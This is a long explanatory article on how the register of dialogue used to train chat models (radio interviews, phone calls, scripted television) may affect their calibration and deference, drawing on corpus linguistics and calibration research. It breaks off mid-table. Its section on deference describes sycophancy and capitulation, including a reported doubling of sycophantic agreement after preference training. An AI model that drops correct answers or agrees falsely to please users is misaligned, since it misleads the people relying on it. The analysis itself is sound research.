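# How the register of training dialogues shapes an assistant's confidence and deference

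## Register, calibration and deference: the ideas needed

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are language models, programs that produce text by predicting the next word or piece of a word. They learn to converse largely from examples of dialogue. People talk differently in a broadcast interview, on the phone and in a forum thread, and linguists call each such variety of language a register. A model that learns from a register may pick up how sure its speakers tend to sound and how readily they agree with each other, as well as its vocabulary.

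If asked for the capital of Mauritania, an expert guest on the radio might answer, "The capital is Nouakchott, on the Atlantic coast." A friend on the phone might answer, "Oh, um, Nouakchott, I think? You might want to check." Both name the right city, but the guest makes a flat statement to an audience that cannot reply, and adds a detail nobody asked for. The friend speaks in the first person, weakens the claim with "I think" and leaves the listener room to disagree. A phrase that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "I think", is called a hedge. One that strengthens it, such as "certainly" or "I'm sure", is called a booster.

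The guest used no booster and hardly needed one. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people questions about obscure capitals, along with the opening words of an AI system's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening contained a booster, and about as often when it was plain. When it contained a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. The sample was small and American, and the game was imaginary, but the results suggest that listeners take plain statements as confident ones, so counting words like "certainly" would miss much of the confidence in a transcript.

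### What a register is

Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, define a register as a variety of language associated with a particular situation of use, including the speakers' purposes. The wording follows from the situation. Friends talking face to face address each other and discuss their own lives, so they often say "I" and "you" and ask questions. A news reporter addresses no one in particular and rarely does either. Almost all of these features appear in more than one register, but at different frequencies.

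Register is distinct from topic, dialect and personal style. In one conversation that Biber and Conrad reproduce, friends walking to a restaurant move from a PhD in Chicago to a cinnamon sweet to the lights on a plaza, but their register stays the same and they keep using pronouns and questions as before. Dialect depends on the speakers' region, class or ethnic group, so a radio guest who rings her sister after the programme keeps her accent but changes her register. Personal style reflects an author's taste rather than the demands of the occasion.

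In practice, register and topic often vary together. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, list topic among the things associated with register. For example, interviewers ask about policy more often than about household matters such as dinner. Training one model on interviews and another on phone calls therefore probably changes the topic as well as the register.

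A large mixture of text doesn't necessarily average out the differences between registers. Biber (2012), in *Register as a predictor of linguistic variation*, argues that an average over a general collection of texts describes no actual register. One of his examples is the optional "that" in sentences like "I thought that you did it". Speakers in conversation left it out 86% of the time, newspaper writers 27% and academic writers 6%. The mean is about 40%, which fits none of the three registers.

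Biber also warns against confusing a preference with a rate. Speakers in conversation prefer the possessive "'s" to "of", but conversation contains only about 800 "'s" possessives per million words, against about 9,000 in newspapers, because newspapers use far more possessives of every kind. Similarly, one set of dialogues could contain more hedges per thousand words than another even if a smaller share of its claims is hedged.

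Grieve and colleagues argue that a language model always models some variety of language, whether or not its developers know which. They describe the dialogue that ChatGPT models as much less diverse and much more artificial than everyday English conversation.

### From base model to assistant

Developers train an assistant in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of general text. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but has no settled role in a conversation. All later training is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example replies to example prompts. Preference training often follows, in which people or other models rate replies and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning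 from human feedback, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as rewarding outputs that align with human preferences and penalising those that do not.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of models, describes this sequence, followed by a final stage of reinforcement learning. Other developers skip a step. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that Mellum 2, a model with a strong focus on programming, went from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, without human feedback.

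The arithmetic of the first two stages is simple, and it matters for register. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), which proposes a new model design, gives the standard formulas. For a text of $S$ tokens, the pretraining loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$L_{\text{pretraining}} = -\frac{1}{S-1}\sum_{t=1}^{S-1}\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the next token in a phone transcript is the "I" of "I think". If the model gave it a probability of 0.05, that token adds about 3.0 to the sum (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.5, it adds only about 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model towards the words the speaker used, including the hedge. The formula doesn't depend on whether the speaker was right or how much reason they had to be sure.

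Fine-tuning uses the same loss with a switch, $m$, attached to each token:

$$L_{\text{fine-tuning}} = -\frac{\sum_{t} m_{t+1}\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)}{\sum_{t} m_{t+1}}$$

The switch is 1 for tokens in the assistant's replies and 0 for everything else, including the user's messages. This practice is well established. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, counted the loss only on the assistant's tokens, and *Command A* (2025), on a model for business use, describes masking the prompt. For the version of Mellum 2 that answers without a written chain of reasoning, the developers counted the loss on every assistant turn and masked all other tokens.

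So the model gets direct practice in writing like the assistant, but not like the user. The user's words still affect what it learns because they remain in the condition to the right of the bar, so the model learns how an assistant talks *to* someone who writes that way. Developers can also do the reverse. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trained a simulated user by computing the loss on the human side of real chat logs.

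When someone turns an interview into fine-tuning data, the model learns the manner of whichever speaker they put in the assistant role, host or guest. Pretraining has no such roles, so the model learns from every speaker.

The finished assistant also keeps traces of earlier stages. In initial runs, the Mellum 2 developers included no dialogues in which the model introduces itself, and it consistently claimed to be an assistant built by Google, although they had used no Google model to generate training data. The most likely source is pretraining text. Later stages can also change behavior considerably. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement in one Olmo 3 model more than doubled after preference training. We therefore cannot tell from an assistant's confidence or deference alone which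 stage produced it.

### Calibration, and two kinds of confidence

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the plain version: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. To put a number on the mismatch, researchers sort $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin, and weight each gap by the bin's share of the answers. This is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

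$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives one of three confidence levels each time.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.07. If the model gives the same 100 answers in a more assured voice, with every confidence level 0.1 higher, the gaps become 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the ECE rises to 0.13.

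ECE doesn't distinguish too much confidence from too little. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. In the example, it rises from 0.03 to 0.13. A low ECE also doesn't show that a model can tell which of its answers to doubt. A model that gave 75% confidence on all 100 questions and got 75 right would have an ECE of zero.

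Across eleven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, Michael and colleagues found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The gap depended heavily on the difficulty of the question. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death. They put the chance of being within one year at 34.2%, when it was actually 9.6%, and the chance of being within twenty years at 80.5%, when it was actually 92.0%. A change in the questions can therefore look like a change in a model's tendency to be overconfident or underconfident, so models have to be compared on the same questions.

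Those percentages are stated confidence, the certainty that a reply expresses in words or numbers. A model also has internal probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probability it gives to each answer letter without asking how confident it is. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with internal probabilities in 30 open models and found an average correlation of only 0.135 from question to question. The ECE of stated confidence was 0.287 for instruction-trained models and 0.191 for base models.

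That last comparison is imperfect evidence on whether post-training inflates confidence. The researchers showed the base models two worked examples of how to report a score but gave the instruction-trained models a written format instead, so some of the gap may come from the prompts. Instruction training also changes much besides register.

Studies disagree on whether models' stated confidence or their token probabilities are higher. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested instruction-trained models on hard ten-choice questions and found that their stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above their token probabilities and 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. Michael and colleagues found that token probabilities tended to be higher in GPT-4o and two Llama models. They suggest the likely reason is that their models reasoned in writing first, and once a model has written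 "the answer should be C", the token "C" has a probability close to 1. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) adds that which measure looks better calibrated can depend on how the two are compared, even for identical answers.

One small finding suggests that stated confidence is partly a way of talking. In the age-at-death test, 91.4% of the confidence figures that ordinary chat models gave were multiples of five, a habit people share. In the models where Michael and colleagues could check, fewer than 1% of token probabilities were multiples of five.

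### Deference, capitulation and sycophancy

Deference means giving weight to a claim because of who makes it, whether an authority or the user, and is often sensible. Capitulation is narrower and means dropping an answer the model has already given because the user objects. For example, a model capitulates if it correctly names Nouakchott as the capital of Mauritania, then switches to Nouadhibou when the user writes "I don't think that's right". Sycophancy means sacrificing accuracy to agree with or flatter a user. It includes distinct behaviours, such as endorsing a false claim and praising a weak essay. Unlike capitulation, sycophancy can occur in a model's first reply.

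Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a yardstick for how much deference is too much. Say a model is 80% sure of one of two options, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other. The model's confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.3}{0.8\times 0.3+0.2\times 0.7}\approx 0.63$$

It should be less sure and keep its answer.

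*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested how models revise an answer after receiving advice. The models chose between two latitudes for a city, then saw the choice of a second, fictitious model along with its supposed accuracy. They changed their answers less often when they could see what they had first chosen. Google's Gemma 3 12B switched in 13.1% of trials when its first answer was displayed and in 32.5% when it was hidden. However, the models also gave opposing advice far more weight than supporting advice, which departs from Bayes' rule. The adviser was presented as another model, and the researchers measured confidence from internal probabilities, so the result concerns deference in general and not giving in to a user's complaint.

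A model can be both overconfident and too deferential. Overconfidence concerns how sure it is before anyone objects, and deference concerns how far an objection moves it. If anything, an overconfident model should be harder to shift. If it starts at 95%, the same adviser should bring it down only to 89%. A model that states 95% and then gives in when challenged has both faults, and fixing one may not fix the other. Confidence and deference therefore need separate measurements, even though the radio guest and the friend on the phone may make them look like opposite ends of a single scale.

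A fair test of register would also have to keep knowledge constant. *Register Always Matters* (2025) pretrained models on separate registers and found substantial differences in benchmark accuracy, and a change in accuracy changes calibration even if the model's tone stays the same. The cleanest design would train two copies of one base model on the same questions and correct answers, with the answers written in the radio guest's voice for one copy and in the friend's voice for the other. Comparing the two copies would show whether register alone changes the model's confidence or deference.

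## How broadcast talk differs from everyday conversation

The radio guest and the friend on the phone are exaggerated examples. In corpora (large collections of real speech or writing), friends use more hedges than public speakers do, but they also use more boosters of some kinds, and much of their hedging doesn't express doubt.

### Measuring the distance between registers

Linguists often compare registers using multidimensional analysis, which Douglas Biber introduced in *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988). It is based on the idea that registers differ in groups of linguistic features whose frequencies rise and fall together, so counting one feature at a time misses most of the pattern. Researchers now use it to study specialised registers, learners' English and a range of other languages (Biber 2019).

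The 1988 study drew on a corpus of published British writing, a corpus of British speech and a set of letters. Biber counted 67 grammatical features in each text, including contractions, questions, nouns and past-tense verbs, and converted the counts to rates so that he could compare texts of different lengths. He then ran a factor analysis, a statistical procedure that finds groups of features whose rates vary together. For example, texts with many contractions tend to have many uses of "you" and few nouns. Each group is called a factor, and each feature has a loading, a number that shows how strongly it is associated with the factor. A linguist then works out what the features in a group have in common and names the factor as a dimension.

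The first and largest dimension runs from "involved" to "informational" talk. *Dimensions of English*, a University of Bamberg teaching guide to the method, lists verbs of thinking and feeling (with a loading of 0.96), contractions (0.90) and second-person pronouns (0.86) among the strongest features on the involved side. The informational side includes nouns (−0.80), long words (−0.58) and prepositions (−0.54). People produce the involved pattern when they talk in real time about themselves and to each other, and the informational pattern when they have time to pack facts into sentences.

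To score a text, the analyst first works out how unusual its rate of each feature is:

$$z = \frac{F-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $F$ is the rate in the text, $\mu$ is the average rate across the corpus, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely texts spread around that average. The text's score on the dimension is the sum of the $z$ values for features on the positive side minus the sum for features on the negative side. A register's score is the average over its texts.

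Lancaster University's case study *Conversation and speech in American English* gives figures for this calculation. Its texts average 1.24 hedges per thousand words, with a standard deviation of 1.46, so a text with 4.16 hedges per thousand scores $+2$. Nouns average about 210 per thousand, with a standard deviation of about 71, so a text with 139 scores $-1$. Nouns are on the negative side, so their score is subtracted, and subtracting $-1$ raises the total by one point.

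These are Biber's 1988 scores on the first dimension, rounded to whole numbers.

| Register | Score |
|---|---|
| Telephone conversations | 37 |
| Face-to-face conversations | 35 |
| Spontaneous speeches | 18 |
| Interviews | 17 |
| Prepared speeches | 2 |
| Broadcasts | −4 |
| Academic prose | −15 |

The dimension adds up standardized scores for 28 features, so the 18 points between face-to-face conversation and interviews amount to about two-thirds of a standard deviation per feature. The gap between face-to-face conversation and broadcasts is about 1.4 standard deviations per feature. An interview is still closer to a phone call than to an academic article, since the guest has to find words on the spot.

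The broadcasts category, which scores −4, includes sports commentary. The Bamberg guide reproduces a sample in which a commentator follows a football from player to player. Commentators describe what is in front of them and have nobody to answer. Radio guests belong with the interviews, which score 17, so using −4 for "broadcast dialogue" would roughly double its distance from everyday conversation.

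The recordings are also old and British. The Lancaster study repeated the analysis on American texts, most of them from around 1990, and got scores of 29 for conversation, 15 for public speech and −9 for academic prose. It calculated its averages from its own corpus, so the scores don't match Biber's, but the order is the same.

The occasion is a better first guess than personality for why people on the radio talk the way they do. In *Linguistic Variation Across Texts*, Gracheva (2023) studied 112 people who had each produced language in several registers, including emails, business memos and text messages. Register explained a major share of the variation between texts, while age, gender and individual identity explained essentially none. Texts within a register also varied a good deal, with finer differences in purpose and topic. These findings don't rule out that producers pick unusually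 assured guests.

### Hedges, boosters and doubt

The first dimension measures involvement, not confidence. In the Bamberg guide's table, hedges load on the involved side at 0.58, as do emphatics such as "really" and "a lot" (0.74) and amplifiers such as "completely" (0.56). Texts rich in hedges therefore tend to be rich in these boosters too. Speakers who score low on the dimension use fewer of both and make more plain statements, which the people in Zhou and colleagues' experiment relied on almost as if they contained a booster.

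The Lancaster case study reports standardised scores for each group of words. These scores convert back to roughly the following rates per thousand words.

| Feature | Conversation | Public speech |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges ("maybe", "sort of", "almost") | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Emphatics ("really", "just", "a lot") | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Amplifiers ("absolutely", "completely", "very") | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Verbs of thinking and perceiving ("think", "know", "see") | 24.6 | 16.2 |

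Americans in conversation used about 50% more hedges than public speakers did. They also used far more emphatics, but fewer amplifiers. Conversation had about four boosters (emphatics and amplifiers combined) for every hedge, and public speech had nearly five, a much smaller difference than the caricature suggests.

The word lists behind these figures are crude. They count "just" and "so" as boosters, though these words often don't strengthen a claim. The hedge list omits "I think", probably the most familiar hedge in English, because the method groups "think" with "know", "see" and "remember". The public speech comes from lectures, sermons, political speeches and two long meetings about school tests, and includes no interviews. The figures are also rates per thousand words, so they don't show what share of claims are hedged or boosted.

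Courtroom evidence comes closer to an interview, with one person asking, another answering and a jury listening. Forchini (2018), in *The Applicability of Movies in Legal Language Teaching*, found 0.89 hedges per thousand words in transcripts of well-known American trials, about a third of the Lancaster rate for conversation. Emphatics were also scarce, at 3.8 per thousand. The comparison is rough because the counts came from different programs, but it again shows both hedges and emphatics becoming less frequent as talk becomes more public.

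Hedges also take different forms in different registers. "Seem" and "appear" were most common in the Lancaster study's academic prose, where "sort of" would look odd. Biber lists words that typically accompany the verb "have" in different registers. People in conversation have "no idea", which admits a gap in their own knowledge, while writers of informational prose have "no evidence of" something, which describes a gap in what is known generally. A radio expert can use the written form and say that the evidence is thin without sounding unsure, and a search for "maybe" and "I think" would miss that hedge.

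Brown and Levinson, in *Politeness* (1987), treat many everyday hedges as ways to soften an imposition or a disagreement. Someone who tells a friend "I sort of think you should ring your mother" may have no doubt about it. *Dingsbums und so*, a study of attitudes to vague language, found that people associate vague expressions with closeness and keep some of them for family and close friends. They considered these forms out of place in formal settings, where a speaker might seem lazy or incompetent. A radio guest therefore has a reason to drop "sort of" on air, even without knowing any more about the subject than in private conversation.

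*Hedges and Boosters in Women's and Men's Speech* (Holmes, 1990) distinguishes two uses of "I think". The tentative use often comes at the end of a sentence, as in "It's on Tuesday, I think". The deliberative use adds weight to an opinion. *The Functions of "I Think" in Political Discourse* (Simon-Vandenbergen, 2000) found politicians using the deliberative kind in interviews, as in "I think the public deserves better". Listeners rely heavily on stress and pitch to tell the two apart, but an ordinary transcript records neither.

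### How a news interview works

In everyday conversation, nobody decides in advance who will speak next, for how long, or what sort of thing they will say, but in a news interview most of this is settled beforehand. Greatbatch described this arrangement in *A Turn-Taking System for British News Interviews* (1988), and Clayman and Heritage gave a fuller account in *The News Interview* (2002). Both works belong to conversation analysis, the moment-by-moment study of recorded talk.

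In a broadcast interview, the interviewer asks questions and the guest answers them. If the interviewer leads up to a question with a couple of statements ("Unemployment has risen for a third month. Your own adviser has resigned"), the guest normally waits for the question. In everyday conversation, a friend would probably respond to the first statement at once. The guest's answer may run to many sentences, and the interviewer stays quiet until it is time for the next question.

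In everyday conversation, someone listening to a long story keeps saying things like "mm hm", "right" and "oh really". News interviewers leave out nearly all of these responses, though audiences rarely notice. Clayman and Heritage connect this omission with two requirements of the job. Interviewers are supposed to be neutral, and "right" after a minister's claim could pass for agreement. They are also asking on behalf of an audience, and an "oh" would suggest that the answer was meant for them rather than the audience.

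Counts from telephone calls give a rough idea of how much listener response is missing from broadcast talk. *Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech* (Stolcke et al., 2000) used about 205,000 hand-labelled utterances from Switchboard, a corpus of American phone calls. About 19% were signals like "uh-huh" that only show someone is listening, and another 5% expressed agreement. In the Lancaster study, "yeah", "mhm", "okay", "oh" and "hm" were among the ten words that most distinguished American conversation from a large British reference corpus. The research on news interviews is based on close study of recordings and doesn't give a comparable percentage.

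Most of what looks like assent in a Switchboard transcript is a listener saying "go on" (19%) rather than agreeing (5%), so training on phone calls may do less to teach a model to agree than the transcripts suggest. Switchboard's callers also discussed topics that the researchers had set. *Telephone interactions* treats Switchboard as a separate variety from calls between friends and family and from calls to customer service, and compares all three with face-to-face conversation.

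People also disagree differently in broadcast talk. Pomerantz's *Agreeing and Disagreeing with Assessments* (1984) showed that in conversation people usually agree promptly but delay disagreement with a pause, a "well" or a token "yeah, but". Greatbatch's *On the Management of Disagreement between News Interviewees* (1992) found that guests interviewed together often disagreed at once and without softening. The interview format let them do this without confronting each other directly, because they were answering the interviewer.

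The news interview format probably also reduces hedging. A friend's "you know?" or "does that make sense?" asks for a sign of understanding, but interviewers are expected to withhold such signs, so guests have little reason to ask. Guests also have a guaranteed turn, so they have less need to check whether the listener is still following. This is an inference from how the format works, and a fair test would have to count hedges in the same people's interviews and private calls. Other broadcast talk can be closer to everyday conversation. Chat-show hosts laugh, sympathise and tell stories of their own, and many podcasts sound more like two friends talking.

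### Scripted talk

Film and television dialogue, conversely, is fully scripted but looks spontaneous by the measures above. Quaglio, in *Television dialogue and natural conversation*, compared transcripts of the American sitcom *Friends* with a corpus of American conversation. The two were so alike on Biber's dimensions that he judged the show a fairly accurate model of conversation for learners of English. Forchini gives a first-dimension score of 35.3 for a corpus of American films, almost the same as Biber's figure for face-to-face conversation.

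Television dialogue differs from real conversation in the features that bear on confidence. Quaglio found that *Friends* and real conversation differed in vagueness and in emotional language. *American television and off-screen registers* (Berber Sardinha and Veirano Pinto, 2017) summarises Monika Bednarek's study of another American series, *Gilmore Girls*. Its characters use more emotional and emphatic language than people in real conversation, less vague language and fewer fillers. Bruti (2019) likewise says that film and television dialogue in general matches conversation in its interpersonal features but not in its vague language.

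A likely reason is that viewers lack the shared memories that let friends say "that thing with the guy", and writers have only a couple of minutes in each scene to make their point. Whatever the cause, a high score on the first dimension can hide a shift from hedges towards emphasis, since both raise the score. Someone who chose film scripts as a stand-in for casual talk based on that score alone could end up with conversational grammar but unusually emphatic speakers.

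In Forchini's courtroom data, trials in ten films, including *A Few Good Men* and *Erin Brockovich*, scored 12.5, while real trials scored 19.2. Surprisingly, the scripted trials were less conversational than the real ones. She regards the scores as close, but the gap is more than a third of the distance between interviews and face-to-face conversation in Biber's data. Real participants used about twice as many discourse particles (words like "now" at the start of a remark) and more contractions. The film characters used more amplifiers, 2.5 per thousand words against about 1.7. The film sample is only 38,000 words, so one unusually conversational screenplay could change the result.

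Scripted shows also differ in how closely they resemble natural conversation. *TV shows, authenticity, and language learning* compared a soap opera and a sitcom with natural conversation and found the soap opera closer in features tied to real-time interaction and to expressing feelings. To find out how far television has a single way of talking, Berber Sardinha and Veirano Pinto assembled a corpus of 930 texts from 191 American programmes, ranging from live politics and news to reality shows and films.

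### What editing takes out

Models trained on text learn from transcripts of broadcasts rather than the audio, and transcripts leave out much of the speech.

Ordinary speech contains many false starts, repeated words, self-corrections and fillers such as "um". *Disfluency Rates in Conversation* (Bortfeld et al., 2001) reports about six of these per hundred words when pairs of people talked about pictures. A producer may cut some of them from a recorded interview. A transcriber who wants a readable page removes most of the rest, along with overlapping speech and the short "mm" a listener says while someone else is talking.

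Suppose someone is asked for the capital of Mauritania and answers, "It's, um, Nouak-, Nouakchott, I think, yeah." A clean transcript might drop the hesitation, leaving "It's Nouakchott, I think." A heavier edit, for length, might also drop the hedge, leaving "It's Nouakchott." Both edits keep the answer, but after the second, a speaker who struggled to recall the name seems to have known it readily.

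Hesitation carries information about how sure a speaker is. Smith and Clark, in *On the Course of Answering Questions* (1993), asked people general-knowledge questions and had them rate how strongly they felt they knew each answer. When the feeling was weak, people took longer to answer and were more likely to say "um", to hedge or to let their voice rise at the end. Brennan and Williams, in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing* (1995), found that listeners use such cues to judge how much a speaker knows. So a clean transcript removes some of the evidence that a speaker is unsure. Not every "um" signals doubt, though, since people also say it while planning a long sentence about something they know well.

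In *The Hansard Hazard* (2007), Mollin compared recordings of debates in the British Parliament with the published transcripts. The editors had removed hesitations and unfinished sentences, but they had also replaced some of the speakers' words and grammar with more formal and conservative choices. The staff who prepare broadcast transcripts may not do the same, including those at NPR, the American public radio network whose interviews researchers have turned into a dialogue corpus. Still, Mollin's finding is a reason to compare a sample of any corpus of broadcast transcripts with the audio before treating its hedge rate as the speakers' own.

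Unless an interview is live, editors also choose what to keep. A producer cutting forty minutes of tape to fit a six-minute slot is likely to drop an answer in which the expert got lost, and correcting for missing "um"s won't recover it.

### Whether broadcast experts have earned their confidence

Experts on air may sound surer than their knowledge justifies, so a model that copied their tone along with their facts might be poorly calibrated. The best-known evidence comes from *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), for which the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some 82,000 forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. They gave probabilities for outcomes such as whether a government would lose power or a country's growth would speed up. On the whole, they did little better than someone who gave every outcome an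 equal chance, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not.

The experts whom the media sought out most were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. Tetlock links this to how they think. Some experts, whom he calls hedgehogs, explain most things by one big idea, while others, the foxes, draw on many ideas and keep noticing exceptions. The foxes forecast better, but the hedgehogs make better guests because a short slot has room for a single bold story but not for a string of qualifications. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner add that the hedgehogs relied on words like "moreover" in their reasoning, while the foxes relied on "but" and "however".

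This evidence has limits. The link between fame and overconfidence is a correlation. Producers may choose people who are already overconfident, or years of being asked for firm opinions may make people that way, and these explanations would have different implications for what a corpus of interviews contains. Tetlock's experts also gave their probabilities privately, as numbers, so the study doesn't measure what anyone said on air.

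More importantly, he asked them about the political future, which is among the hardest things to ask an expert. Radio guests spend much of their time explaining things like how a vaccine works or what a court decided yesterday, and they may be fully justified in stating these flatly. Even forecasters can be well calibrated when they get quick and unambiguous feedback. Murphy and Winkler, in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), found that when American weather forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time. Broadcast experts' confidence is probably well justified when they explain settled facts but poorly justified when they predict politics, and they often do both in the same interview and the same voice.

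In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* (2004), Price and Stone showed people the forecasts of two imaginary financial advisers. One gave moderate, well-calibrated probabilities, and the other gave more extreme ones that were not well calibrated. People tended to prefer the extreme adviser and to believe that this adviser knew more. A preference for a confident manner also appears among people who rate chatbots' replies.

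But people may like a confident manner rather than certainty itself. In eleven experiments with 4,806 participants, Gaertig and Simmons, in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), confirmed that advisers who said they were "not sure" got worse ratings. Advisers who gave a range, a numerical probability or a plain "more likely than not" did not, and people choosing between two advisers more often picked one whose advice was uncertain. A radio expert could therefore say "about 60%, and here is why" in a firm voice without being rated worse. On this evidence, audiences do not force experts into false certainty, though hosts and short slots still might.

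In *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013), Sah, Moore and MacCoun found that participants who were given advisers' records rated the confident but inaccurate ones low. When the record was missing or cost money, participants followed confident advisers whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser sounded, the less willing participants were to pay for the record. Broadcast listeners mostly can't easily check a speaker's record either, since a guest who predicts an election in March seldom comes back in November to discuss the result.

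## What models trained on each kind of talk have been shown to do

Broadcast talk is much easier to collect than private talk. NPR publishes transcripts of its programmes, while a researcher who wants phone calls between friends has to recruit the callers, record them and transcribe the calls. Broadcast collections therefore tend to be far larger, which makes it hard to tell whether a model learned something from the register or just from having more text.

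### Interviews, phone calls and written small talk

For *INTERVIEW*, Majumder, Li and colleagues (2020) gathered transcripts of 105,848 conversations from seven NPR programmes between 1999 and 2019, about 10,000 hours of talk. In the 23,714 conversations with one host and one guest, guests used twice as many words per turn as hosts and a vocabulary 1.6 times as large. Hosts asked five times as many questions as guests, and 40% of hosts' turns included a question.

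The researchers then fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by today's standards. They trained one copy on the NPR interviews and another on DailyDialog, a set of 13,118 short conversations that people wrote to imitate daily life. A third was trained on CALLHOME, a set of 120 casual half-hour phone calls. They tested every copy on unseen text from all three sources.

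Their measure was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text. If $L$ is the average loss per token on the test text, calculated as in pretraining, then

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gave every next token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were picking at random from 20 tokens each time.

| Fine-tuned on | Size of dataset (words) | Perplexity on NPR interviews | Perplexity on written dialogues | Perplexity on phone calls |
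|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain GPT-2) | – | 35.20 | 57.19 | 137.21 |
| NPR interviews | 126.7 million | 17.77 | 32.85 | 51.40 |
| Written dialogues | 1.4 million | 50.05 | 11.63 | 82.67 |
| Phone calls | 0.3 million | 32.10 | 33.30 | 28.19 |

Each copy did best on its own kind of dialogue, as expected. On both written dialogues and phone calls, the interview copy did better than every other copy that had not trained on that kind. Majumder and colleagues call its lead large and conclude that interviews teach a model the patterns of natural spoken conversation.

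On phone calls, the copy fine-tuned on interviews had a large lead over the copy fine-tuned on written dialogue, typically assigning about 60% more probability to the speakers' words. The interview copy also did better than the model without fine-tuning. But the comparison included no other spoken corpus, and the interview corpus was 90 times as large as the written one.

On written dialogues, the copy trained on interviews barely beat the copy trained on phone calls, although its dataset was about 420 times larger. Their scores of 32.85 and 33.30 differ by 1.4% in the probability of a typical token. Word for word, phone calls may well teach a model more about everyday dialogue than interviews do. Training a copy on only 0.3 million words of interviews would have checked this, but the paper reports no such test.

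The first row of the table shows that plain GPT-2, trained on web pages, predicted interviews far better than phone calls. That fits Biber's scores, which put interviews closer to written prose, though differences in transcription probably explain some of the gap.

The researchers also tried DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 further trained on 147 million Reddit threads. Its perplexity was above 500 on all three test sets, much worse than plain GPT-2's. The researchers take this as a sign that forum threads don't resemble natural speech, but the gap may also have a simpler cause, such as the special separators that DialoGPT expects between turns. After fine-tuning on interviews with speaker labels, however, DialoGPT predicted hosts' turns better than GPT-2 did, with a perplexity of 15.3 against 17.3.

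None of these figures measures confidence. A model can lower its perplexity on NPR by learning that guests rarely say "I guess", but also by learning politicians' names or how hosts introduce a topic.

### Learning who is speaking

To learn to sound like an expert from interviews, a model has to learn the guest's manner separately from the host's. Majumder and colleagues trained models to play only the host, because each guest appears rarely and relies on knowledge from outside the conversation. They computed the loss only on the host's replies, as assistant training does with the assistant's replies.

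The resulting models asked questions about as often as real hosts did, in 53% to 59% of the turns tested compared with 55%. Their replies were shorter, at about 20 words compared with 29, and in the examples the researchers examined, the models, unlike the real hosts, didn't add new information. An assistant trained this way would mostly ask its users questions, and it wouldn't provide evidence of what a model learns from playing the expert.

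The models also learned differences between individual hosts. The researchers had a model write a reply as one host, then checked whether it gave that reply a higher probability under that host's label than under nine others. A model without host labels passed this test 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance, while the best model with labels passed 33% of the time. So even a small model can learn to associate a way of speaking with a label when it has plenty of examples, in this case about 87,000 host turns.

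Everyday conversation has no such labels. Umair, Mertens and colleagues, in *Can language models trained on written monologue learn to predict spoken dialogue?*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on up to 28 conversations between pairs of students, about 170,000 words in all. The transcripts labeled the students Speaker 1 and Speaker 2, but the labels referred to different people in each conversation. The model could still learn from them whether the speaker had changed.

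The test used pairs of short turns. After someone asks "Why'd you turn off the AC?", "I'm hot" makes sense from the same person, while "Sam did" makes sense from the other. The researchers measured the model's surprisal at the second turn, which is the sum of $-\log p$ over its words. If the model handled the exchange correctly, surprisal should be higher when the second turn is attributed to the wrong person.

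These are the average results for the model trained on 28 conversations, arranged by the wording of the second turn.

| Second turn | Same person continues | Other person speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the same person ("I'm hot") | 26.88 | 25.97 |
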